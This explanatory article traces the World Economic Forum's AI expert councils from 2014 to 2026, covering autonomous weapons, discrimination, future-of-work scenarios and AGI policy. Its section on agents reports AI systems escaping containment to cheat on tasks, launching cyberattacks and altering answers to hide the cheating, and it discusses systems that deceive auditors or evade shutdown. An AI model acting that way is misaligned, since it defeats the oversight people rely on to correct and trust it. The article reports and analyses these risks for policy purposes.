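# The World Economic Forum's expert councils on artificial intelligence

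## What the councils are, and the first one on AI (to 2016)

The World Economic Forum is a not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva. Its best-known event is the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, which drew nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries in January 2026. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971 as the European Management Forum, and it took its present name in 1987. Companies pay for most of its work. The Forum counted a record 973 partners in its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), and the accounts list income from membership, partnership, event registration and donations.

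The Forum runs a network of expert councils, small groups of specialists who work on one subject for a fixed term and publish through the Forum. Artificial intelligence (AI) became one of those subjects in 2014. The current AI council covers artificial general intelligence, and its term ends in December 2026.

### From Global Agenda Councils to Global Future Councils

The Forum's own chronicle, *A Partner in Shaping History*, dates the idea of "Global Agenda Councils" to 2007 and the creation of the network to 2008, when the first 68 councils met in Dubai. UNAIDS (2008), the United Nations AIDS programme, whose director attended, dated that meeting to 7–9 November. The better founding date is 2008, since no council had met before then.

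Each of those early councils had 15 to 30 members, who met every quarter, three times online and once in person at the Dubai summit. The Forum wanted their discussions to inform its other activities, especially the Davos meeting two months later. At the first summit, held during the financial crisis, the 700 participants called for a "fundamental reboot" of the world's economic systems. The Forum responded by launching a review of global governance at Davos in January 2009.

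The network then grew. In *1,500 world leaders, pioneers and experts volunteer to tackle global challenges* (2014), the Forum announced that it had recruited about 1,500 volunteers for the 2014–2016 term. It grouped them into 86 councils, including six "meta-councils" that drew members from across the network to address questions too broad for any single council.

In 2016 the Forum replaced the whole structure with a smaller one, the Global Future Councils. Their first meeting opened in Dubai on 13 November with 35 councils and more than 700 experts, according to the Forum's *Forward Thinking* (2016). There was some continuity with the old councils. The government of the United Arab Emirates was still the host, and when the Forum invited journalists to the first Annual Meeting of Global Future Councils (2016), it advertised "last year's participants", meaning those of the old summit. Besides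 the number of councils, the theme changed. The new network was to prepare the world for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's term for the combined effect of technologies such as AI, robotics and biotechnology.

The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the meeting, had a representative on each of the 35 councils in 2016 so that ideas from the meeting could go straight into national projects.

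### How a council works

The Forum's concept note, *The Network of Global Future Councils*, sets out the rules for the 2025–2026 term. The term runs from March 2025 to December 2026 and began with 35 councils of about 20 experts each, around 700 people in all. By the Dubai meeting of October 2025, the Forum counted 37 councils. Experts can join only at the Forum's invitation. Two prominent people in the field co-chair each council, and a Forum employee manages its operations and the papers and other products it must deliver by the end of the term.

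Members meet online through the term, and once a year the whole network gathers in the Emirates for two days to work on or finish its papers and to contribute to the programme for Davos. The Forum publishes the results on its website and presents them at its events. The Forum's centres, the departments that run its standing programmes on technology, trade, energy and so on, largely decide what happens after that. A council can advise a government or a company but has no power over either.

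For its council on artificial general intelligence, for example, the Forum picked the subject and the people and framed the first question, and the experts supply the answers. The *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page lists two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Akiko Murakami, who directs Japan's AI Safety Institute. The council's manager, Audrey Duet, works at the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence. The Forum describes artificial general intelligence there as the aim of creating machines with "human-like cognitive abilities and self-teaching capabilities". It first asked the council how to explore the path to such machines and what part open source should play. It had already circulated almost the same wording in its preliminary descriptions for the *2025-2026 Term of Global Future Councils*.

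By the Forum's count in *Cybersecurity and other critical issues take centre stage as experts meet* (2025), a third of council members come from business and a third from universities and think tanks. The rest are public figures or work for international organisations and civil society groups. These shares have hardly changed since 2009, when business and academia each supplied 32% of Global Agenda Council members.

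The network's total size has varied. Hayes (2020), in *CMU Researchers Named to World Economic Forum Global Future Councils*, reported 40 councils of 20 to 30 experts for a one-year term, 2020–21, with more than 1,000 members in all. For the next term in the table below, the Forum reported around 600 experts on its *Global Future Councils* page and 30 councils in *World Experts Gather in Dubai to Tackle Global Crises* (2024). The Forum has made the network larger or smaller by adding and dropping subjects, while the average council has stayed between about 17 and 25 members throughout.

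AI has had a council of its own under at least four names:

| Term | Councils on AI and close to it | The whole network |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to 2016 | Global Agenda Council on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics | 86 councils, about 1,500 experts |
| October 2020 to September 2021 | Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity | 40 councils, over 1,000 experts |
| March 2023 to December 2024 | Global Future Council on the Future of AI | 30 councils, about 600 experts |
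| March 2025 to December 2026 | Global Future Councils on Artificial General Intelligence, on Autonomous Systems, and on Jobs and Frontier Technologies | 35 councils at the start, about 700 experts |

AI was also among the subjects of the first Global Future Councils in November 2016.

Two other Forum bodies have similar names but do not belong in this table. The Global AI Council was one of six groups set up in May 2019 by the Forum's technology-policy centre, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Its co-chairs were Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global AI council to address governance gaps*. The AI Governance Alliance, which dates from 2023, is a mass-membership initiative. Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum* counts over 600 members from more than 460 organisations.

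### The Council on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics

When the Forum announced the 2014–2016 term, its list of issues included "Artificial intelligence, robotics and smart devices", alongside development goals, food insecurity and cyber security. At the close of the November 2014 summit, Mohammed Al Gergawi, minister of cabinet affairs of the host country, the United Arab Emirates, told members that robots and AI were bringing "a new era in human progress". He also announced that his government and the Forum were preparing a $1 million award for robotics in health, education and social services, according to the Forum's *World's Biggest Brainstorming Meeting Closes with Focus on the Impact of Technology* (2014).

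The council's best-known member was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He was vice-chair, according to a biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *International Petition against Autonomous Weapons*. Other members included Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies how people converse with machines, and Corinna Lathan, chief executive of the engineering company AnthroTronix.

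All three led discussions at Davos in January 2015, according to the programme in Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015). Russell took part in a Berkeley session on whether machines would come to make better decisions than people, which included a talk on "the realities of artificial superintelligence". Cassell took part in a Carnegie Mellon debate on whether the risks of advanced robotics outweighed its opportunities, with topics including jobs, disaster response and care at home. Lathan's panel, which included the Archbishop of Dublin, discussed whether people would remain masters of their technologies. The universities ran two of the three events, and most of the speakers belonged to no AI council, so the discussions cannot count as the council's own findings.

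### The letter on autonomous weapons

The members were most vocal about war. Russell defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can locate, select and attack human targets without human intervention. In July 2015 thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, hosts the letter on its website. By 15 January 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had counted 3,037 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 from other people.

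In *Robots in war*, an article on the Forum's website, Russell (2016) reported that the signatories included "many members" of the Global Agenda Council on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Russell was well placed to know, but he gave no names or number, and with councils averaging about 17 people, "many" might mean eight or fifteen. The members signed as individuals, and there is no sign that the council adopted the letter as its position. The Forum attached its usual notice to the article, stating that the views were the author's alone.

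Russell's main argument in the article is that autonomous weapons would let a few people kill on a large scale. Using a million rifles takes a million soldiers, with something close to a whole state to support them, whereas a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell therefore regards them as weapons of mass destruction that shift power from states towards terrorists and criminal groups. They would also suit a repressive government, since bribes and pleas for mercy would not work on them. He also argues that they threaten stability. When two such systems fight, the predictable one loses, so each side has a reason to build unpredictable weapons, which are hard to control.

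The main counter-argument Russell addresses comes from the roboticist Ron Arkin, who thought that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Russell answers that this holds only if armies use the weapons in the same places and numbers, and against the same targets, as they would have used soldiers, which is like expecting cruise missiles to replace spears one for one. It is also inconsistent to claim both that well-trained soldiers break the laws of war so often that robots would do better and that dictators would never set their robots to break them. The reply is strong against the claim that total civilian deaths would fall, but weaker against a narrower version of Arkin's view, that a law-abiding army might do less harm with such weapons in a given battle. Against that version, the case for a ban has to rest on the weapons spreading to everyone else. Russell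 concedes that it would be difficult to verify a treaty and to stop civilian technology from being diverted.

On 21 January 2016 Russell made the case at Davos, in a televised session that the Forum ran with *Time* magazine under the title *What If: Robots Go to War?* (2016). The other speakers were Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and Sir Roger Carr, chair of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. The fullest account, *Experts on killer robots at Davos*, comes from an advocacy group, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and misprints the year as 2015. According to the campaign, all four speakers wanted a legally binding agreement. Carr's support was surprising, given his position. He said that removing the human from the decision was "fundamentally wrong", but he also put the potential market at $20 billion.

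The audience was less worried. In a poll, 88% of people in the room and 55% of those voting from outside agreed that, if attacked, they should have autonomous weapons to defend them instead of human "sons and daughters". The panel called this naive. The wording may explain part of the result, since people had to choose between machines and their own children, and the question was about defence. The open letter was about offensive weapons, so a person could answer yes and still sign it.

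Russell wrote in January 2016 that the next 12 to 18 months of talks would be crucial. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### The survey of November 2016

On 12 November 2016, the day before the first Global Future Councils meeting opened, the World Economic Forum (2016) released part of a survey of nearly 900 experts. The Global Agenda Councils had already ended. The Forum had asked the experts which emerging technologies needed better governance. AI and robotics, a single item in the survey, came first and biotechnologies second, and the Forum called these two "clear outliers". Energy capture and storage came third, blockchain fourth and 3D printing last of the twelve.

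The survey was part of the research for the Forum's yearly Global Risks report. Two companies in the insurance business, Marsh & McLennan and Zurich, supported the report, and executives from both commented in the announcement. John Drzik of Marsh called existing controls on AI "at best inadequate". Firms that sell insurance and advice on risk have a commercial interest in the subject, though that alone does not make the ranking wrong. The Forum still gathers opinion this way, and used the Dubai meeting of October 2025 to run surveys for its 2026 reports.

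Six years before ChatGPT, a large group of people whom the Forum regarded as experts put AI at the top of the list, which is decent evidence that worry about its governance did not begin with chatbots. The ranking is poor evidence of how dangerous AI was. The announcement gives only the order of concern, without percentages or any account of how the Forum chose its experts or how many of them knew the technologies they were ranking. The question also mixes two judgements, how much harm a technology could do and how far the existing rules fall short, and a respondent could have put AI first for either reason. The ranking also did not show what better governance would consist of. An expert who wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons and one who wanted clearer rules so that companies could sell more robots would have given the same answer.

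## Papers on discrimination, jobs and governance, 2016 to 2022

The November 2016 survey left open what better governance of AI would involve. In March 2018, one of the first Global Future Councils proposed an answer for one problem, discrimination, in the white paper *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*. Over the next four years, the Forum's experts turned to the much larger question of what the economy would be like if machines could do nearly all work. The Global AI Council, which was not a Global Future Council, produced most of that later work.

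### The 2018 paper on discrimination

The white paper came from a council on human rights, not AI. The council sat from 2016 to 2018, and UNICEF's *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning* describes its members as experts from universities, civil society and industry. Its co-chair, Erica Kochi, had co-founded UNICEF Innovation, part of the UN children's agency. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported when it released the paper that the council had spent several months on research and on interviews with industry experts, academics and human rights professionals.

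In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples, such as past loans, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The council accepted that a well-designed system could remove some human bias. It also accepted that the technology affects many other rights, including privacy, but it focused on discrimination because of growing evidence that the problem mattered to a wide range of companies, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning*.

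Discrimination can enter through the data. A lender may train its program on records from cities and then wrongly turn down people from the countryside, who leave fewer digital traces. A program for the criminal courts may learn from records that reflect a history of discrimination. An employer's program may filter applicants by education and so exclude people from poorer families or less prestigious universities. The Forum introduced these as recent examples of failure, but it described all three as things that could happen and named no company or court. The examples explain the mechanism well but don't show how common it was.

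Discrimination can also enter through the design, even when the data are sound. A summary published the following year under the same title, *How To Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes In Machine Learning* (2019), lists five ways this can happen. A company may choose the wrong algorithm, or build one with features that discriminate by accident. It may leave people out of the process, or understand the system too poorly to notice the discrimination. The fifth is deliberate discrimination that nobody checks.

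The council asked companies to adopt four principles: active inclusion, fairness, a right to understanding and access to redress. In its lending example, active inclusion would require the bank to consult a wide range of people before building the program, including rural borrowers, who might point out that they pay most of their bills in cash. Fairness would require it to decide what a fair result is for this product and test the program against that standard. The right to understanding would require it to tell applicants that a program had helped to decide, and to give reasons they could follow. Access to redress would give a rejected farmer a visible way to challenge the decision and have a person look at other evidence, such as receipts from crop sales. Redress depends on the right to understanding, since people who do not know that a program rejected them have little reason to appeal.

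Fairness is the hardest of the four to apply, because the council left each company to define it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people from the city and 1,000 from the countryside apply to a bank for loans, and that 800 of the city applicants and 600 of the rural ones would repay. A program that predicted perfectly would approve exactly those people, so the approval rate would be 80% in the city and 60% in the countryside. If the bank insisted on a rate of 70% for both, it would refuse 100 city applicants who would have repaid and lend to 100 rural applicants who would not. Approving exactly those who would repay and approving both groups at the same rate could each be called fair, but the bank can equalize the rates only by making loans it expects to go bad or by refusing good ones.

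Better data would help with the part of the gap that comes from missing records, but it has limits. Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist from the 2014–2016 council, later made this point about facial recognition in a World Economic Forum podcast. These systems make more mistakes with groups that have few examples in the data, but no single set of faces would be representative in Namibia, Japan, Iceland and Mongolia alike. Using a system can also create new gaps. If one kind of person starts to avoid streets with cameras, the next round of data will contain fewer of them.

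Redress has a different weakness, because the paper named no one to enforce it. The council wanted companies to make non-discrimination part of their human rights due diligence, the ongoing checks a company makes to avoid causing or contributing to abuses. It relied on companies because few governments had yet written rules for the new technologies, although Analytics India Magazine noted that Germany already had a law on self-driving vehicles. A bank that follows the four principles may well treat its customers better, but if a bank ignores them, its customers need a regulator or a court, which the paper could not provide.

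### The Global AI Council

The Forum announced a council for AI policy as a whole at Davos in January 2019. Kai-Fu Lee, one of its two co-chairs, said it should help solve three problems: ethics, the protection of personal data and the replacement of human jobs, according to Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"* (2019). The council first met in San Francisco that May, alongside five Forum councils on other technologies. VentureBeat reported that the six councils had more than 200 members in total.

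The Global AI Council advised the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and met online twice a year. Its members included company executives, government ministers and people from nonprofit groups. The council published the report *The AI Governance Journey* in October 2021 and a report on jobs a month later.

The Global Future Council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity was active during the same period and left a much smaller public record than the Global AI Council.

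### The question behind "Positive AI Economic Futures"

The report on jobs grew out of a dinner on the "new digital economy" that Russell attended at Davos in 2015. Many distinguished economists, including several Nobel laureates, spoke about AI and unemployment instead. In 2019 he suggested to Kay Firth-Butterfield, the head of AI at the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, that they bring together economists and science fiction writers and ask them what kind of world they would want their children to live in if machines did almost all the work.

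Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée, a senior adviser at the consulting firm Roland Berger, started the project in April 2020 as members of the Global AI Council. Their hypothesis was that AI would eventually be able to do "the great majority of what we currently call work", both physical and mental. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* (2020), they compared the outcome they feared to life on a cruise ship, where everyone is a comfortable passenger.

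Many economists doubted that machines could cause lasting mass unemployment, because of what they call compensating effects. When a machine does a job more cheaply, society gets richer, people spend the extra money on other things, and the displaced workers find jobs supplying them. In the podcast, Russell answers with a thought experiment in which every person on Earth acquires a twin who is more cheerful, less often hungover and willing to work for nothing. Nobody would keep a job, because the twins would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. This is a good argument about the end point, where machines can do everything, but it doesn't show how fast we get there or what happens on the way. Compensating effects could keep creating jobs as long as there is some work that only people can do.

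Russell gave examples of jobs at risk in the nearer term. In a modern warehouse, robots already carry the shelves to a worker, who stands in one place and picks out the goods. He estimated that three or four million people worldwide do this work. A robot with a good enough hand could replace them almost at once, since the company has already arranged everything else around machines. Self-driving taxis would threaten the jobs of about 25 million drivers. Russell thought retraining would absorb only some of these people, because the world does not need billions of data scientists and it is hard to turn someone who has driven a truck for 25 years into a carer for the elderly.

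### How the workshops ran

The meetings moved online because of the pandemic. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell directs, organised the first online meeting with the Global AI Council in April 2020, according to CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020). The money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that recommended up to $50,000 for the Forum to hold a workshop. The workshop's subject was prosperity, but Open Philanthropy made the grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

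The most detailed account is of a workshop for around 90 people in December 2020. Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, designed it with the game designer Randy Lubin in two weeks, and described it in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*. Small groups worked through five exercises:

- They listed what would become abundant in the new world and what would become scarce as a result, in the way that abundant information has made attention scarce.
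- They chose the qualities that society should try to improve and ways to measure them. Another group then worked out how the pursuit of those measures could go wrong.
- They wrote four newspaper headlines about the last obstacle to a good future: the obstacle, a promising development, a setback and the final success.
- They described the institutions and social movements of their world. Partway through, the organisers announced an earthquake with millions of casualties, and the groups had to see how their institutions coped.
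- Each person took on the role of someone living in that future and discussed, in character, what they owed society and whether their life had meaning.

After the workshops, the team interviewed 14 leading economists, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, where one contributor was studying. In all, more than 150 people took part, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons and the science fiction writers Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby. The Forum published the resulting report, *Positive AI Economic Futures*, on 22 November 2021 in partnership with Russell's centre and Roland Berger. Russell led the report with Daniel Susskind, an economist at Oxford.

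### The six futures

*6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) summarised the six futures that came out of these conversations. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, set out the main obstacle to each. The table combines the two.

| Future | What it would be like | Main obstacle | Suggested policies |
|---|---|---|---|
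| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger and people everywhere share the gains | A few billionaires could end up owning all the important assets | A global tax regime, redistribution, better unemployment insurance |
| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without excessive power | Digital markets concentrate wealth and power in a few "superstar" firms | New forms of company ownership, updated antitrust law |
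| Flexible labour markets | People adapt and find work in new professions | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often the worst placed to take new ones | Retraining later in life, stronger safety nets |
| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation and builds tools that increase the demand for workers | Tax systems favour automation | Taxes on automation where necessary, rewards for technology that complements workers |
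| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the unsafe and boring tasks, and people do more rewarding ones | AI could make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets | Stronger unions, workers on company boards, protection of working conditions |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Basic needs are met and people find purpose in unpaid activities | Some people would find a life without work meaningless | A universal basic income, perhaps with conditions such as education |

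Two of the six futures, shared prosperity and realigned companies, concern who gets the money and power, and either could be combined with any of the other four. The main choice among those four is whether most people still have paid jobs, as they do in all but the last.

The three futures with jobs are hard to reconcile with the project's hypothesis that AI can do the great majority of work. If it can, a flexible labour market helps only if enough new professions appear that machines cannot also fill. Human-centric AI avoids this problem because society chooses not to automate, but a country that taxed automation would still have to compete with countries that did not. Only the sixth future is based on the hypothesis as stated, but it also depends most on people finding a purpose without employment, which no policy can guarantee.

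The participants split in the same way. One camp welcomed the end of traditional work, which would leave people free to explore, improve themselves and volunteer. They usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They admitted that schools hardly prepare people to shape a life without economic constraints.

The other camp saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it would mean accepting that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. Its members expected people to earn a living from services that only humans can provide, or that customers prefer to get from humans, such as therapy, tutoring, life coaching and community-building.

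Russell argued for such jobs in the podcast. He said people have a natural advantage in understanding one another because they have the same nervous systems. For example, anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer knows how it feels when someone else does it. Many of these jobs pay badly now, which Russell attributed to a lack of scientific knowledge. Parents care enormously about their children but pay a babysitter $5 an hour, while a surgeon who mends a broken leg gets $5,000. The surgeon has a body of science to draw on, he said, and the babysitter has almost none. If researchers learned as much about how to improve another person's life as they know about bones, people who applied that knowledge could charge for it.

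One half of the second camp's case is weaker than the other. The report concerned machines that outperform people at essentially every task, which would include therapy and tutoring. That leaves customers' preference for a human being, which might support many jobs, as live music has survived recordings. How many depends on tastes that nobody in 2021 could measure.

Both camps made the same two demands. Schools and scientific research would have to change direction, either to prepare people for fulfilling lives without work or to make them much better at caring for and teaching one another. Governments would have to ensure that the gains from automation were fairly distributed.

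### Why good futures were hard to describe

Russell and Susskind found no agreement on what future to aim for, and thought one reason was that people hardly discussed what would be desirable. They warned that none of their six futures was clearly achievable or desirable.

Russell blamed the habits of the two professions he had brought together. Science fiction contains worlds that seem pleasant to live in, but economists can see that the incentives would not work and that people would stop doing what the story depends on. Economists rarely invent anything and instead suggest changing a tax or an interest rate. At the Davos dinner they had proposed private unemployment insurance, which struck him as absurdly small for the problem they had just described.

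Masnick offered a simpler explanation, based on his own work with writers. Stories need conflict, and a world without serious problems is boring, so the headlines and the earthquake were there partly to add some conflict. He also saw a risk in requiring a happy ending. Scenario planners normally start from the forces at work and follow them wherever they lead, and organisers who fix the ending in advance may lose the surprises that make the exercise useful. The six futures are therefore best read as a list of aims and the obstacles to each, not as evidence of which outcome is likely.

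### The 45-year forecast

Russell and Susskind cited a survey of leading computer scientists, published by Grace and colleagues in 2018, to show that the subject was urgent. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. Catenacci defines this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

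Respondents at the time were less confident than the summaries suggested. The forecast gave only a 50% chance, and respondents disagreed widely, with some expecting such machines much sooner and others much later or never. Russell gave a different figure in the podcast, putting the experts' median at around 2045, and said he was more conservative than that.

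## From generative AI to artificial general intelligence, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Forum reorganised its AI work around generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. It held a Responsible AI Leadership Summit in San Francisco in April 2023, and in June it launched the AI Governance Alliance, a mass-membership body. It kept a small expert council on AI alongside the Alliance, and in 2025 it set up a council on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

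### The Alliance and its new name

The Alliance started with three workstreams, on safe systems, responsible applications, and governance and regulation. IBM and the consulting firm Accenture helped lead it as "knowledge partners", according to the Technical University of Munich's notice *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. The Alliance's first three papers, published at Davos in January 2024, covered the same three subjects. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) introduced the papers and warned that AI could widen the gap between people with and without access to digital technology.

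The Forum has since renamed the AI Governance Alliance the AI Global Alliance. A September 2025 playbook still used the old name, but the new one was in use by the January 2026 Davos meeting, when Imperial College London's *New UK Centre for AI-Driven Innovation launched at World Economic Forum* described the Alliance as the largest network of its kind. The abbreviation AIGA fits both names, and the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* page applies the new name even to the 2023 launch.

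The work changed along with the name. Two of the three original workstreams dealt with safety or regulation, compared with only two of the seven now listed on the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page. The other five cover industry, national competitiveness, energy, companies built around AI, and an award for successful uses of AI. The group for AI developers and chief science officers, which Digital Watch listed as "Safe Systems and Technologies", is now called "Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities", though it still works on technical safeguards.

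The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) still placed both the Alliance and the AI council in the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The Alliance and the AGI council now belong to the Centre for AI Excellence, whose head, Cathy Li, also oversees the Alliance, according to the Forum's *Cathy Li* page. A network of independent centres around the world still uses the older name. The Forum opened the first of these in San Francisco in 2017 and soon added centres in Japan and India, according to its *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025).

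A recent addition to that network, the European Centre for AI Excellence, opened in Paris in January 2026 with the technology event VivaTech as its host, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026). It is separate from the Forum's own Centre for AI Excellence and does not house the AGI council.

### How a council differs from the Alliance

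| | Council on AGI | AI Global Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 20 experts | 603 people from over 500 organisations on one Forum page, over 1,200 people from over 600 organisations on another |
| How they join | The Forum invites each person | The Forum invites organisations to become partners |
| Duration | One term, to December 2026 | Since June 2023, with no stated end |
| Output | Five short papers on AGI | Reports on AI in business, energy, national strategy and regulation |

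Companies fund both bodies, at least indirectly, because they pay for most of the Forum's work and the Forum's staff run both. The bodies differ more clearly in who helps to write their papers. The Alliance published seven reports between January and June 2026, and the Forum's *Our Reports* page credits a consulting firm as collaborator on every one: Accenture on three, Bain on two, and Capgemini and Kearney on one each. These firms sell advice on adopting AI, so they gain if readers reorganise their companies around it. The Forum credits no consulting firm on the page that lists the AGI council's papers.

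The AGI council's papers are mostly about what could go wrong, but the council sits inside a centre that exists largely to spread the use of AI. The World Economic Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence* page reports more than 200 business partners and just over 20 governments. It lists "impactful AI innovation and adoption" first among the centre's three aims and trustworthy technology third.

### The 2023–24 council and value alignment

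The Global Future Council on the Future of AI started from the World Economic Forum's question of how people could better understand and harness new, stronger forms of AI, and understand their opportunities and risks. These included foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied data and then adapt to many tasks.

The council's white paper, *AI Value Alignment*, followed in October 2024. The Forum includes it in the Alliance's list of reports but names the council as its producer. The same list includes a paper by another Global Future Council, the one on data equity, about fairness in the use of data.

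The white paper describes value alignment as making AI technologies reflect "core human and societal values". The council proposed practical frameworks for building ethical principles into a system at every stage from development to deployment. A related article, listed on the Forum's *Centre for AI Excellence* pages, recommends approaches tailored to the setting, input from many kinds of people and continuous audits to guide AI ethically "across cultures".

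That article is in tension with the paper's subtitle, *Guiding Artificial Intelligence Towards Shared Human Goals*. Suppose a company sells a hiring program in two countries, and employers in one of them routinely ask women whether they plan to have children. A program tailored to local custom would ask the question there, but one that followed a shared standard of equal treatment would not. Somebody has to decide which values are shared and which are local before anyone can audit the program. The 2018 paper on discrimination had the same problem when it left each company to define fairness.

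### The council on artificial general intelligence

The next council studied a narrower and more speculative subject, artificial general intelligence. The World Economic Forum first named Benjamin Larsen as its manager, and Audrey Duet later took over. The council published a primer in October 2025, the month of the network's meeting in Dubai, and four briefing papers between April and July 2026. The Forum lists all five publications on the council's page and mentions no plans there for a council after December 2026.

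The Forum had originally asked about "the critical role of open source", the practice of publishing software or AI models so that anyone can use and change them. But its summaries of the five papers do not mention open source, and concentrate on safety, competition between countries, and preparation.

The primer, *Preparing for Artificial General Intelligence*, covers changing forecasts of when AGI might arrive, emerging risks, AI systems that do AI research on their own, and competition. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation can help build the next, and AGI could arrive sooner than forecasts based on past progress suggest. Competition makes it harder to slow down at that point, because a developer that stops to test its system may fall behind one that does not.

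In the primer, the council advises governments, companies and researchers on how to increase transparency, improve safety and strengthen international coordination. Transparency matters for coordination because governments can hardly agree on limits to research they cannot see.

### International coordination and the US position

In *International Collaboration and Strategic Competition* (April 2026), the council argued that countries now need to work together because the stakes of AGI are global. It set out a framework for global governance, risk management and coordinated action. The stated goal was for advanced AI to bring "resilience, competitiveness and broadly shared prosperity".

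Competitiveness is the awkward item in that list because only one country can be ahead, whereas all countries can become more resilient or prosperous at once. The leading country has the most to lose from a joint limit on development, and its agreement also matters most.

President Donald Trump took roughly this position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and intended to stay ahead, according to Reuters' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* (2026). He added that his country would be careful.

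Other countries and some companies wanted more. France's foreign minister was to chair a Security Council meeting on AI the next day, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to ask for agreed ways to measure what AI systems can do and how well companies safeguard them. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required "practical solutions". The United Nations had scheduled its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, with a preliminary report from a scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs.

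Trump's speech makes a framework for global governance much less likely in the near future, because the leading AI power has publicly rejected anything it regards as global control. The speech does not refute the council's argument, because if the risks are shared, they remain shared whether or not one government accepts joint rules.

Smaller agreements look more promising. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of common threats, including AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. A government can accept such a system without slowing its own research, and it gains warnings it might otherwise miss. This is a limited form of coordinated action, so the modest parts of the council's proposal may be more realistic than the whole.

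### Agents that act against instructions

The council's other paper of April 2026, *Agency, Misalignment and Control*, concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. The council warned that agents were quickly gaining autonomy, which brought new risks of misalignment, deception and loss of control. An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. People lose control of it if they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The council made recommendations to developers, organisations that adopt agents and policymakers.

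Alignment had become a harder problem than it had been in the 2024 white paper. Continuous audits work well if a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If it can deceive its auditors, a clean audit may mean only that the system recognised the test. The auditors then need other evidence, such as records of everything the system did, and they need limits on what it can access in case they are wrong.

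Five months after the paper, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that such things had already happened. He said that in recent months, agents developed by leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. His examples cover all three of the paper's risks: agents breaking their instructions, concealing it and escaping containment.

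The incidents support the warning but don't show how far the danger extends. An agent that breaks out to cheat on a task is still trying to complete the task, or at least to appear to have done so, unlike an agent with lasting aims of its own that tries to avoid being shut down. Better tests and stronger containment might prevent the cheating, but an agent trying to stay in operation would have a reason to work around both. Bengio also co-chairs the council, so the speech and the paper are not independent assessments.

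### Preparing without a date

The council's *Timelines and Policy Preparedness* (May 2026) argued that preparing for AGI matters more for policymakers than predicting when it will arrive. AGI could transform economies, labour markets, national security and the balance of power between countries, but governments often delay because nobody knows when it will come. The council recommended scenario planning, in which officials work out what they would do in several possible futures, along with "no-regrets actions" and evidence-based governance.

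A no-regrets action is worth taking whichever forecast turns out to be right. For example, hospitals need to protect their computers against attack even if AGI never comes. The idea was already circulating in Washington. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in the US Capitol where participants discussed no-regrets steps against misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and loss of control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

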